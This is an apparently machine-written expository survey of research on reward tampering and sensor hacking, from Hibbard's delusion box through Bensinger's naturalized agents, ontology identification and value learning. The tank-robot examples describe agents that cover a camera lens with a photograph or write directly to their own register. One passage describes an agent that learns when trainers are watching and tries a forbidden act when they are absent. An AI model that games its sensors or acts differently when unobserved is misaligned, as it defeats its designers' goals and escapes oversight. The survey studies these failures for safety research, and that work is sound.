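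### A goal the agent can see

In the second example, the goal is about a variable *s* that the agent observes directly. It keeps its value for four turns and then takes a new one at random. The agent's observation *o* equals *s* unless the agent uses the box to set *o* itself. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess from the previous turn equals *s*.

With the box off, the agent predicts *s* correctly on three turns out of four and half of the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. With the box always on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5.

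This example makes it easy to compare Hibbard's agent with one whose goal is to match its guess to the percept *o*. The second agent can make any guess and have the box show the same value on the next turn.

| The guess has to equal | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| the percept *o* | 0.875 | **1** |
| the variable *s* | **0.875** | 0.5 |

The two agents can have the same model and the same beliefs about the box, but only the agent with the percept goal gains by using the box.

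However, the agent with the world goal doesn't need to see *s* on every turn. One accurate look after each random change is enough, and the agent could use the box on the other three turns without doing any worse at its goal.

### Why the agent keeps its utility function

Hibbard proves, under three assumptions, that an agent with no use for the box won't change its utility function to one that would make the box useful. The agent discounts the future at a constant rate, so each turn counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. The environment can neither read nor change the agent's program. The agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, so it stays as it is in a tie.

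Each policy chooses both an action and the policy that will take over on the next turn. The agent's own policy, π\*, always chooses the pair that has the highest value under its present utility function. Suppose that, after some history, the best choice were to take action *a*′ and switch to a different policy π′, and that every choice that keeps π\* were strictly worse. In particular, taking *a*′ and keeping π\* would be strictly worse.

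The value of each option is an average over the possible next observations, so after at least one of them π′ must be worth more than π\*. Both policies then have the same history, scored by the same utility function, so the current turn contributes equally to both. The advantage of π′ must come from its choice of the next action and the next policy. But π\* chooses the best possible pair by definition. This is a contradiction, so the agent never hands over.

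The tank robot would therefore refuse to change its goal to "the register holds a 1", for the same reason that Ring and Orseau's reward seeker guards its code. Hibbard notes that the proof doesn't require the utility to be model-based. The same principle is used in later work on reward tampering, where agents plan with their current reward function.

The agent can still improve its model of the world by fitting past data with λ(*h*), which doesn't require it to predict whether a new model would be better.

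The second assumption is hard to satisfy in practice, and Hibbard acknowledges that other agents might corrupt an agent's implementation. He suggests that it would be useful for the agent to model its own hardware, but his framework leaves the hardware out.

### What the designer has to supply

The designer of a model-based goal must describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned a model. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can write the goal directly. In the physical world, the designer knows only part of the environment, but can supply names, photographs, recordings or tables of numbers for the agent to match with structures in its model. The method can't work if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Hibbard doubts that any other method would do better, because a reward signal accurate enough to guide an agent already depends on a good deal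 of knowledge about its environment.

The match can fail. "The variable that the agent does not observe" identifies *r* only because exactly one variable is hidden. The description would be ambiguous if two were hidden and would fit nothing if none were. Hibbard also mentions the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to recognize both John Smith and his health. An agent that finds no match either fails or tries to find one by learning more. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not discuss how it would work. Working out how to do this matching is the problem of ontology identification.

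Even a successful match is of little use if the model is wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard says that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. His point is that inaccurate models cause failures much simpler than self-delusion. But they can cause self-delusion too. Suppose that whenever the tank robot tried Photo during training, somebody happened to be topping up the tank by hand. The robot might learn that Photo raises the water with probability 0.95. Since Fill works with probability 0.9, the robot would choose Photo and cover its own lens in an attempt to fill the tank.

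Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his approach with two examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent's actions never affect the environment variables, so it only has to watch and guess. This makes its task easier than that of a tank robot, which has to choose between changing the water and changing the image. The same reasoning should apply to the robot if its model is accurate, but neither example tests that.

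In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard describes a further problem: an agent that learns its goals from human values might find it easier to change people's values than to satisfy them. For example, the tank robot could persuade the owner to be content with an empty tank. Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates the outcome at one time using the values people hold at another. If the robot has to use the values the owner held before their conversation, an empty tank still counts as a failure.

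### Mennen's utility over programs

An agent that relies on its single most probable model ignores all the others that fit its data. Mennen (2012), in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, kept AIXI's full range of programs and changed what it maximizes. Mennen replaces the rewards with a utility *U*(*q*, *y*), where *q* is the program and *y* is the sequence of the agent's actions. The agent chooses its policy to maximize

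Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *U*(*q*, *y*),

where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, *y* is the sequence of actions that the policy produces when it interacts with *q*, and the sum covers the programs that fit the history so far.

A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in the simulated world, including things the agent never observes. If a program simulates a tank, *U* can depend on the simulated water instead of the percept the program outputs. Mennen concluded that such an agent would not hack its own input.

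Anja, whose earlier post he was answering, pointed out in the comments that his agent could be redescribed as one with a utility function over histories. After Photo and a percept of 1, suppose that only two programs still fit. The water is low in one and high in the other, and the first has three times the weight of the second. The history is then worth 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. In general, its value is the weighted average

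*U*(*h*) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) *U*(*q*, *y*) / Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(*q*)),

with both sums taken over the programs that fit *h*. An agent that maximizes this function makes the same choices as Mennen's, and Mennen agreed that the translation works.

A utility function over histories can therefore express a goal about the world. Hibbard's *u*(*h*) does too, because it estimates hidden states to compute its value. But this translation mixes what the designer values with what the agent believes. If the two programs had equal weights, the same history would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.25, even though the designer's values had not changed.

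Anja's other objection was that the designer still has to specify which combinations of programs and actions involve a delusion box. Mennen thought AIXI could cope with this, since it considers both the program in which things are as they seem and the one that produces the same percepts while doing something else in the background. His answer covers the agent's uncertainty about which program is true, but not how to write a *U* that can find the water in an arbitrary program. Mennen's agent has a goal about the world only if somebody can write that function, and a contributor to the decision theory discussion had foreseen in 2002 that this would be difficult.

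### Any continuous utility function

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) returns to utility functions over histories and treats them more rigorously. It defines a version of AIXI that can maximize any continuous utility function of its actions and percepts. A function is continuous here if events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly. A function that equals 1 if the tank stays full forever and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because a single failure after a million years would reduce the utility from 1 to 0. A count of the turns on which the tank is full is continuous if later turns are given less and less weight.

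If the utility function is not continuous, there may be no best policy. Mennen gave the example of an agent that can choose *a* or *b* on each turn and receives 1 − 1/*n* if it first chooses *b* on turn *n*. The agent always receives more by choosing *b* one turn later, but it receives 0 if it never chooses *b*. Wyeth and Hutter later use nearly the same example, and show that a best policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous.

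Some programs stop producing percepts. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them, and its probabilities for the next percept can then add up to less than 1. Many researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The designer then has to decide how much a history that ends early is worth. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They value a policy with a Choquet integral, a kind of average for incomplete probabilities, which here assumes the worst possible continuation.

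Whether the missing probability means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction first. The first turn has a weight of 1/2, and each later turn has half the weight of the one before. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, action 2 is worth 4/3, because the lowest reward in the example is 1 and even the worst continuation gives that on every turn. The two interpretations agree when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative.

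Wyeth and Hutter say that their framework covers the earlier proposals by Hibbard and Mennen. It also covers AIXI's original goal, the discounted sum of its rewards, so an agent in this framework can have either a percept goal or a world goal. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs. He doesn't expect a safe and useful utility function to be easy to write down, and says that the paper does not address that problem directly. For the tank robot, a discounted count of 1s in the register and a discounted estimate of how often the water was really above the line are both continuous, and the framework provides a best policy for each.

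## Agents that hold beliefs about their own sensors, 2013 to 2014

Hibbard's agent and Mennen's variant of AIXI can have goals about the water in a tank, but neither can represent its own memory and processor in its world model. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this gap on Facebook, and Rob Bensinger then wrote up the ideas in a series of essays for the website LessWrong, beginning with *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. Bensinger used the name *naturalized induction* for the problem of learning about the world while treating one's own computations as physical processes in it.

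### One percept, two worlds

Bensinger explains bridge hypotheses with a toy agent called Cai, which sees four patches of color on every turn and has to predict the next four. So far it has seen this:

| Turn | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

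Cai believes that it is the black tile at the center of a closed 3 by 3 grid. Every tile is white, black or gray, and can affect only the tiles that share an edge with it. Cai therefore believes that the four patches show its four neighbors, and it never sees the corner tiles.

Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge, and Hypothesis B has the simpler physics.

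| | Bridge | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. |
| Hypothesis B | The same, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan. | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades. |

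On turn 3, the patch to the north was cyan. Under Hypothesis A the tile there was black, and under Hypothesis B it was gray. If Cai's goal is to see magenta, it has done equally well so far under both, because the percepts are the same. But suppose that Cai wants gray tiles, which is the goal Bensinger later gives it. Under Hypothesis A it had a reason to repaint the northern tile on turn 3, and under Hypothesis B it had a reason to leave the tile alone. On turn 4 Cai sees no magenta at all, yet the grid contains one gray tile under Hypothesis A and two under Hypothesis B, all of them in corners. (The next turn will separate the hypotheses: the western patch should be yellow under A and magenta under B.)

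An agent therefore needs a way to weigh a simple bridge against simple physics, and Bensinger warns against both extremes. An agent free to use any bridge could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate link from each atom to some complex experience. If the agent instead insists on the simplest possible bridge, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its experiences.

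A bridge can also link an agent's data to its own hardware. Bensinger imagines an AI that examines itself under a microscope, finds transistors with positive or negative voltages, and has to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. For the tank robot, this would mean discovering that its percept shows the state of the register. Bensinger opposes building the link in as an axiom, because the designers don't know for certain how an AI's percepts arise from its hardware, and preventing the AI from revising the link would not make them right. An initially correct axiom could also become false if somebody replaced the hardware.

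### Alice and Everett

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes an agent with a bridge axiom. The agent, Alice, is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. A second machine, Everett, represents the rest of the world. Each machine has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape for memory. The machines take turns, and each bit that one writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape. AIXI and its environment communicate in the same way.

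In a small example, Alice considers four possibilities and gives each a probability of 1/4: Everett always answers 0, always answers 1, copies Alice's last bit, or reverses it. Alice writes a 1, and Everett answers 1. That leaves "always 1" and "copies", each with probability 1/2. Both predict that writing a 1 will get a 1 in reply, so if Alice's goal is to receive 1s, it will now write 1 forever without needing to find out which is true.

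A more capable Alice could consider every program that Everett might be running. But it would still take for granted its bridge axiom, which is that a 0 from Everett is a 0 on its own input tape, and a 1 is a 1.

Alice can still learn about cameras under the axiom. Everett's program can simulate a tank, a camera and a photograph stuck to the lens, and send whatever bits the camera would produce. However, Alice can't represent its own tapes and rules as objects inside Everett. Its hypotheses can therefore include damage to the camera, but not damage to those tapes and rules.

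| What happens | What Alice can make of it |
|---|---|
| A photograph covers the lens | Everett sends the bits for a picture of a full tank |
| The camera breaks and sends only 0s | Everett sends only 0s |
| An anvil destroys the camera and the input tape | Nothing, because Alice always expects another bit |
| Someone changes a number in Alice's memory | Nothing, because only Alice writes on its work tape |
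| Someone rewrites Alice's program | Nothing, because Alice's rules never change |

Alice has no hypothesis in which a pill can erase memories, though people can easily imagine such a pill. Bensinger makes the same point with a volcano, which harms a robot by destroying it rather than by sending it unhelpful data. He calls agents like Alice Cartesian after René Descartes, who held that mind and body can each exist without the other. Naturalizing Alice would mean putting it inside Everett, where the same laws would govern both.

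### Why a naturalized Cai looks after its sensor

A tile of a single shade couldn't do much thinking, so Bensinger later draws Cai as a block of nine tiles at the center of a larger grid. It has a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. Cai's goal is to turn as much of the grid gray as it can, and it has a bridge hypothesis about its own body. It can then reason as follows:

1. Its actions depend on what it perceives.
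2. Its perceptions depend on one physical tile, the middle tile on its left side.
3. If that tile fails, its beliefs will match the world less well.
4. Actions based on worse beliefs will produce fewer gray tiles.
5. It should therefore keep the tile intact.

Nobody has to program Cai to value its sensor. The same reasoning applies to its motor and to the part that stores its goal, so Cai would also refuse a pill it expected to change that part. A Cartesian agent can't reason this way about its own tapes, so its programmers would have to foresee each danger and teach the agent to avoid the percepts that accompany it.

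Bensinger describes all this as highly informal, but a constructed example can make it quantitative. Suppose that Cai reaches a new tile each turn, that the tile is equally likely to be white or gray, and that Cai's motor can switch its shade. With a working sensor, Cai switches only the white tiles and so leaves every tile gray. Without a sensor, it leaves a tile gray half of the time, whatever it does. The sensor is therefore worth half a gray tile per turn on average.

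But the sensor is itself a tile. If Cai could turn it gray, ruining it, Cai would gain one gray tile at once and lose half a tile on every later turn. This is worthwhile only if fewer than two turns remain, so Cai protects its sensor until near the end, when it may sacrifice it. An agent whose goal was to see gray would not have this reason to give up its sensor, but it would have a reason to give it false input.

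### Hacking the camera to change the world

An agent with a goal about the world may still tamper with its sensors. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse*, Adele_L suggested that a Cartesian AI with a decent world model could try to make as many paperclips as possible according to that model. Bensinger agreed that somebody could build such an agent, and pointed to Mennen's design. But he worried that it might hack its camera to show paperclips, believing this to be "a godlike way of editing reality as a whole". He said he didn't understand the mistakes of Cartesian agents well enough to rule this out.

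The tank robot shows how the mistake could arise. Give it the goal "water above the line" and a bridge axiom that a percept of 1 means the water is above the line. Suppose too that it has to learn from experience what its actions do, and that the tank, lens and register reset between trials. After many trials of each action, its records look like this:

| Action | Share of trials with percept 1 | What the robot concludes |
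|---|---|---|
| Fill | 0.9 | Fill usually raises the water |
| Photo | 0.95 | Photo raises the water more reliably |
| Write | 1.0 | Write always raises the water |

The robot chooses Write and is certain that the tank is full, although it is dry. The earlier robot came to believe in Photo only because somebody happened to be topping up the tank. This robot can be wrong without that coincidence, because its axiom makes it treat every 1 as evidence about the water.

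A little doubt about the bridge would have prevented this. Say the robot gives a probability of only 0.001 to the idea that photographs raise water, and of 0.05 to the idea that its percept reports the image. Treat the two as independent, and suppose for simplicity that either would be enough to produce a 1. It tries Photo and gets a 1. The probability that Photo raised the water is now

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

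With the axiom, the 0.05 becomes 0 and the answer is 1. The robot can start out thinking it very unlikely that photographs raise water and still end up certain that they do, because the axiom rules out every other explanation.

An onlooker would see the same behavior from a robot that wants the percept itself. The difference appears when both robots learn the truth about their sensor:

| Goal | Believes that a 1 always means a full tank | Knows that the percept reports the register |
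|---|---|---|
| Percept 1 | Write | Write |
| Water above the line | Write | **Fill** |

Correcting the belief makes the robot with the world goal return to the valve. The robot with the percept goal keeps writing to its register, because it was never mistaken about how to achieve its goal. Engineers who find a robot writing to its register therefore need to know which goal it has before they try to repair it. But evidence from a second gauge would not be enough to correct a robot with a bridge axiom. If the second gauge showed a dry tank, the robot would have to conclude that this gauge was broken.

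In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a later essay in his series, Bensinger wrote that a smart AI with values about the outside world would not deliberately hack itself, because it wouldn't expect this to make the world better. This holds for the robot in the bottom right cell of the table, but the robot to its left does expect its hack to make the world better.

### Would a capable learner find itself anyway?

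V_V, another reader of *Bridge Collapse*, doubted that the distinction between Cartesian and naturalized agents was very fundamental. He first pointed out that an agent like Alice could think about an anvil perfectly well if "destroys me" meant that the world enters a state in which the agent can never again achieve its goals. Bensinger accepted this but wasn't confident that such indirect solutions would be enough, because an agent needs to know not only when it will die but also whatever is useful about the physical conditions under which its computations run.

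V_V then argued more broadly that an intelligent agent looks for a model that explains its observations. If a good model has to include the agent, a smart enough agent will learn to include itself, provided it doesn't destroy itself first. Humans, V_V argued, start out as intuitive dualists and revise that view when they see enough evidence. Even people who say they believe in souls know that drugs, injuries and illness can affect how someone thinks.

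In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader called itaibn0 imagined a similar case, in which a single AIXI agent runs on several machines in different places that share their data. When one machine is destroyed, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act in that place. Itaibn0 asked why it would then be careless about losing all of them. Similarly, a tank robot with three cameras could break one, notice that it has less information, and learn to be careful with the other two, even if it had no idea that it was a physical object.

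Bensinger's longest reply to objections like these is *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. They mostly discuss AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time.

Xia suggests giving AIXItl a scanner that could sweep over its own transistors and send it a 0 for each one in a positive state and a 1 for each one in a negative state. The agent would soon have an accurate model of its memory. Bensinger replies that it would learn to predict the scanner's output without learning that its future choices depend on those transistors. The scanner is just another camera, pointed at the agent's hardware. By definition, the agent assumes that it will choose its next action by updating on its present memories, whatever happens to the chip.

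Bensinger also doubts that a partial understanding of sensors would make such an agent careful with them. An agent that has noticed that grit on the camera lens spoils its view might smash the camera to get the lens out of the way. If it thinks of itself as looking out through its hardware, it could expect a clearer view once the camera is broken. He admits that it is hard to say what the agent would expect.

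Xia then proposes training the agent with punishments that grow as it approaches danger. Bensinger answers that the agent would learn what its trainers regard as dangerous and when they are watching. It could notice that a hand moves toward the punishment button before every punishment, and try the cliff edge once nobody is near the button. Training an agent not to damage its memory is harder still, because an agent that has erased its memories may also have forgotten the lesson. V_V's argument is therefore more convincing for a broken camera, which the agent can survive and remember, than for an edit to the agent's own records.

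Bensinger says he thinks of himself as one mind among many, so he can watch other people take a drug, suffer brain damage or die, and draw conclusions about himself. AIXI can predict what happens to other brains, but it has no reason to think it is like them. Full AIXI is not computable, so it does not appear among its own hypotheses, and AIXItl is too large to appear among its hypotheses.

A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argued that AIXI does find something like a bridge. It would look for a law S(*t*) that gives the state of the universe at time *t*, and a function *f* that picks out its input bits from that state, so that its percept is *f*(S(*t*)). If capacitors store the bits, *f* might be "the electric field at these points in space". The field there still has a value after an anvil has crushed the capacitors, so the agent would go on predicting percepts from it.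 If the formula gave a long run of zero rewards, the agent would avoid the anvil, and if it gave high rewards, the agent might seek the anvil out. Either way, the agent would decide based on a quirk of the formula, without understanding that it would be gone.

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader called Cyan remarked that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by a mistake like the one with the anvil if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger agreed that a naturalized design might be necessary but not sufficient. He added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started with no conception of death but eventually developed one. Nobody in these exchanges offered a proof or an experiment to settle the question.

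### Equations for part of the idea

At the end of the dialogue, Xia complains that Bensinger has shown no mathematics for his alternative, and he concedes that this is a reasonable worry. (Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel later proposed a formal theory of naturalized induction, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explained on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).)

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft that does not cite Bensinger, formalizes a nearby idea. Csaky divides everything that affects an observation *o*, apart from random noise, into three parts:

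*o* = *h*(*x*, *s*, *c*).

Here *x* is the state of the world, and *s* is a setting the agent controls, such as the direction of its camera. The third variable, *c*, is a condition in the world, such as bad light or an object in the way. The agent keeps a probability distribution over *c* and revises it as observations come in. For the tank robot, *c* would include whether a photograph covers the lens, so the robot would have a bridge hypothesis about that part of the path.

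Csaky also proves a result that resembles Cai's reason for looking after its sensor. If an agent can learn what it needs to know only under certain sensing conditions, and those conditions don't arise on their own, the agent can succeed only if its actions can influence them. If a photograph has stuck to the lens, for instance, the robot has to be able to remove it. The result is about what the agent must be able to do, not what it would choose to do, which is the subject of Bensinger's argument.

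An agent that aims to predict well can either learn the facts or force the outcome. For example, a robot could drain a tank and predict that it will be empty. In one of Csaky's constructed tests, the world contains four hidden bits. An agent scored only on its final prediction overwrites the thing it has to predict and never looks at the bits. When asked for the bits afterwards, it has to guess, and gets all four right 1 time in 16. An agent that also gets credit for reducing its uncertainty about the bits inspects them and is always right.

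Csaky's agent is otherwise like Alice. Its memory changes only through its own actions and observations, so nothing in the world can edit it directly. Csaky's measure of how well an agent controls its observations by changing the world excludes writing straight to the register. Photo is still possible, because a picture on the lens is part of the world.

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), a follow-up to the essay about Cai, asked whether an agent could do without bridges. An agent uses its percepts to update its hypotheses, so the two play different roles and need something to connect them. Without that connection, Cai would collect its colors and discard them. The only alternative the essay suggested was *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent never revises its hypotheses and instead chooses the single best rule for responding to every possible input.

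A reader called cousin_it explained the approach in the comments on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. The agent has a model of the whole world and a description of its own program, and it searches the model for events that depend on what the program does. It may find its own transistors this way, without a separate bridge. But as with Mennen's agent, the designers would still have to state its goal in terms of the basic contents of the world, and people only know how they perceive a paperclip.

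Another reader proposed giving the agent a module that counts paperclips and a huge penalty for any world in which something has altered the module. Cousin_it answered that the agent might hijack the module's inputs instead. In the tank robot's case, the penalty would protect the program that reads the camera image, but the robot could still put a photograph in front of the lens.

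## Saying which thing in the model the goal is about, from 2015

Suppose an agent gets a reward only while smiling human faces appear on its video input. Soares expects a capable agent to put a photo of many smiling faces in front of the camera and then make sure the photo stays there.

A sensor that is very hard to fool doesn't solve this. The agent achieves the intended goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward, and designers overlook easy ways to get it. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a program evolve an oscillating circuit. The evolved circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

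Soares concludes that judging an agent's success requires looking at what happened in the world as well as at the agent's percepts. Goals about percepts do have one advantage, because an agent's possible percepts stay the same when it replaces its world model, as De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*. A goal about water or atoms may not survive the change.

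### Finding the atoms

Soares uses the goal of making as much diamond as possible to illustrate the difficulty. This goal seems easy to define, and it doesn't require explaining to the agent what makes people happy. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

In Hutter's framework, however, a possible world is a computer program together with a record of actions and percepts. Counting the diamonds in it requires first finding the carbon atoms, which the program may not label. It might keep a list of particle positions, or it might compute a single wave function in which particles appear only as patterns. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model, and finding the goal's atoms in the program's ontology is the problem of ontology identification. Hibbard had assumed that some matching algorithm would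 find them.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* removes as many other difficulties as possible. Its diamond maximizer has unlimited computing power, runs on a Cartesian processor and meets no other agents like itself. Even then, writing its program is a very difficult open problem.

Finding the atoms once by hand is not enough either. The tutorial *Ontology identification* stresses that an advanced agent's representation of the world will probably change in ways its designers did not foresee. Suppose they treat carbon atoms as basic, and the agent then discovers nuclear physics. Its model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and some of the atoms it used to call carbon have eight neutrons instead of six. The designers never specified whether those count as carbon, because they didn't know the question would arise. Soares expects an accurate quantum model to contain something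 that corresponds to atoms, much as a model made of atoms contains something that corresponds to water. But the correspondence may be convoluted and full of such edge cases.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

De Blanc's name for this situation is an "ontological crisis". His agent starts with a model that its designers understand, and they assign a utility to each state in it. Later the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc's method is to build a map φ from the new model to the old one, and to give each new state the utility of the old states that it maps to:

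U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*s*′ | *s*) × U_old(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the old states *s*′, and φ(*s*′ | *s*) is the share of the new state *s* that goes to *s*′.

De Blanc chooses the map between the two models using the agent's actions and percepts, which are the same in both. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. A state should also produce the same percepts as the old states it maps to. De Blanc applies both tests in both directions, and has a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when one probability distribution approximates another poorly.

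His example is an agent in a corridor. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs of the search was roughly this:

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility |
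|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | **1** |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. A goal about the middle of the corridor would become less precise. If the designers had wanted the agent on the old square 3, the new square 4 would have a utility of 1 and the new square 3 a utility of about 0.5.

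The maps are imperfect because four squares can't fully reproduce the behavior of five. An agent on the new square 3 that steps right will certainly arrive at square 4. By de Blanc's figures, going through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and square 5 about 0.5.

The agent's sensors never mislead it in the corridor example, but a constructed version of the tank example shows what can happen when they do. In it, the robot's old model has two states, low and full, and a built-in link that makes the percept 1 exactly when the tank is full. The designers give "full" a utility of 1. The robot then adopts a model with a third state, in which the tank is low but a photograph covering the lens keeps the percept at 1.

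Judged by the water alone, the additional state should map to "low". But "low" in the old model can never produce a 1, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite when an approximation rules out something that happens. The map therefore has to assign the state some share *w* of "full". The mismatch in percepts is −ln *w*, which falls to 0 only when *w* is 1. The low tank with a photograph in front of it now has a utility of *w*. The size of *w* depends on how well the robot's actions match between the models. If *w* exceeds 0.947, Photo beats Fill, even though the designers' goal was about the water.

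The problem comes from the old model's link between tank and percept. If that model had allowed a low tank to produce a 1 with probability 0.05, the additional state could map entirely to "low", with a penalty of −ln 0.05, or about 3, for mismatched percepts. The search might still map the state to "full", but it would not have to. A mistaken link between tank and percept in the first model can therefore become part of the goal in the second.

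De Blanc presents his method as a beginning. He calls it ad hoc, says it would take too long to compute for large models, and leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors are replaced. An agent might also avoid the crisis by never giving up its first ontology. If its hypotheses are rich enough to describe the new physics in terms of that ontology, its utility function continues to apply. Otherwise, the agent becomes more and more confused.

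### What labeled examples can teach

De Blanc's designers write the first model by hand. Machine learning systems often have no such model, and people teach them with examples. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed "environmental goals" as a research problem, asking how to build a system that robustly pursues world goals instead of percept goals. Arbital's *Value identification problem* gives a medical version of the strawberry and webcam example, in which an AI meant to cure cancer sees healthy patients only as pixels.

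Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, uses the term "inductive value learning" for learning what to value from labeled training data. Suppose a person labels a thousand camera images of the tank as "full" or "low". Two concepts fit every label:

- the water is above the line;
- the image looks like an image of water above the line.

More images of the same kind won't help the learner choose between the two concepts, because both predict the same labels. The choice depends on the learner's initial preference, which may well favor the concept about the image. That concept is simpler, because the one about the water also requires a model of a tank, a camera and the light between them. If the image concept is 10 bits shorter, the rule that AIXI uses gives it 1,024 times the weight of the water concept at the start, and the ratio is the same after a thousand images.

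The labeled cases have to include some in which the two concepts disagree. Suppose the person covers the lens with a photograph of a full tank, looks at the real tank and labels the case "low". If people's labels are right 99% of the time, that case reduces the ratio by a factor of 99, to about 10. A second such case reduces it to about 0.1, making the water concept more probable.

This works only if two conditions hold. First, the person labeling has to know about the photograph. Someone who sees only the image will label it "full", which multiplies the ratio by 99 and teaches the learner the wrong concept more firmly. Second, the learner needs some information besides the image. If a photograph and a real tank produce identical pixels, no function of the pixels can give them different labels. A second camera on the other wall would supply the missing information, but then "both images look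 like a full tank" fits all the labels as well. To rule that out, somebody has to fool both cameras and label the result correctly. (Research on eliciting latent knowledge later took up the case in which people can no longer tell.)

### Pointing at what a person values

In programming, a pointer records where something is stored. In *Stable Pointers to Value*, Demski (2017) asks how to give an agent a similar reference to what people value, one that keeps referring to the same thing whatever the agent does.

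Demski starts with a box that computes the agent's utility. A reinforcement learner tries to get a high number out of the box, so it has a reason to alter the box. He calls this the easy problem of wireheading. An agent can avoid it by judging each possible future with its present box, as Hibbard's agent does with its present utility function. That protects the box but not the camera, so a tank robot whose box scores predicted images would still put up the photograph.

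The problem is hard when nobody can write the box because the values are in a person's head. The agent then has to refer to that person's values without being rewarded for making the person easier to satisfy.

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that it is difficult to establish what a goal refers to even if nobody manipulates anyone. It says that human values are functions of latent variables in human models of the world, meaning quantities that a model contains but nobody observes directly. The owner of a fish tank, for example, may want his fish to be comfortable. Their comfort is a variable in his model, and he infers it from how they swim. An AI's model of the same fish might instead contain tissue, oxygen levels and nerve signals.

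The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to the variable in the owner's model. There may be none. Suppose the owner's favorite fish died last week and his daughter replaced it with a lookalike. He still cares how his old fish feels, but nothing in an accurate model corresponds to that.

Using the owner's estimate of how comfortable the fish are would be simpler, but the AI could then succeed by editing the video he watches from work. His estimate would be one more stage in the reward channel, closer to the AI than the fish are. De Blanc's agent has both of its models available to compare, whereas here one of the two is in the owner's head, and he may never have put it into words.

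### Flies and dark spots

Philosophers had already asked a version of this question about frogs. Certain cells in a frog's eye respond when something small and dark moves across its view, and the frog snaps at it. The signal could represent a fly, a small dark moving thing, or a dark spot on the retina, since the three occur together in an ordinary pond. Fred Dretske argued in *Misrepresentation* (1986) that if a creature has only one fixed route from the object to the signal, there are no grounds for saying that the signal represents the object rather than an earlier effect of it, such as the image on the retina. There are grounds if the creature can detect the same object in several ways and can learn new ones, because the object may be all that those ways have in common. By this standard, a register set by one camera is as much about the image as about the tank. A robot that also used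 a float and a scale, and could learn further signs of a full tank, would more plausibly represent the water.

Karen Neander argued in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that what a frog's visual signal represents depends on what natural selection shaped its visual system to do. The system responds to spots on the retina as a means of responding to things in the world, so the signal represents the thing outside. But she took the content to be something small, dark and moving, not a fly, so a frog that snaps at a moving pellet has represented it correctly even though it gets no meal. A camera's designers similarly chose it to respond to light as a means of responding to the scene in front of it, so on her account its signal would be about the scene and not the sensor chip. The signal might still count as correct when a photograph of a full water tank covers the lens, since something with the colors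 of a full tank really is out there. Her account therefore doesn't automatically give an engineer a signal about water.

### Goals about computations

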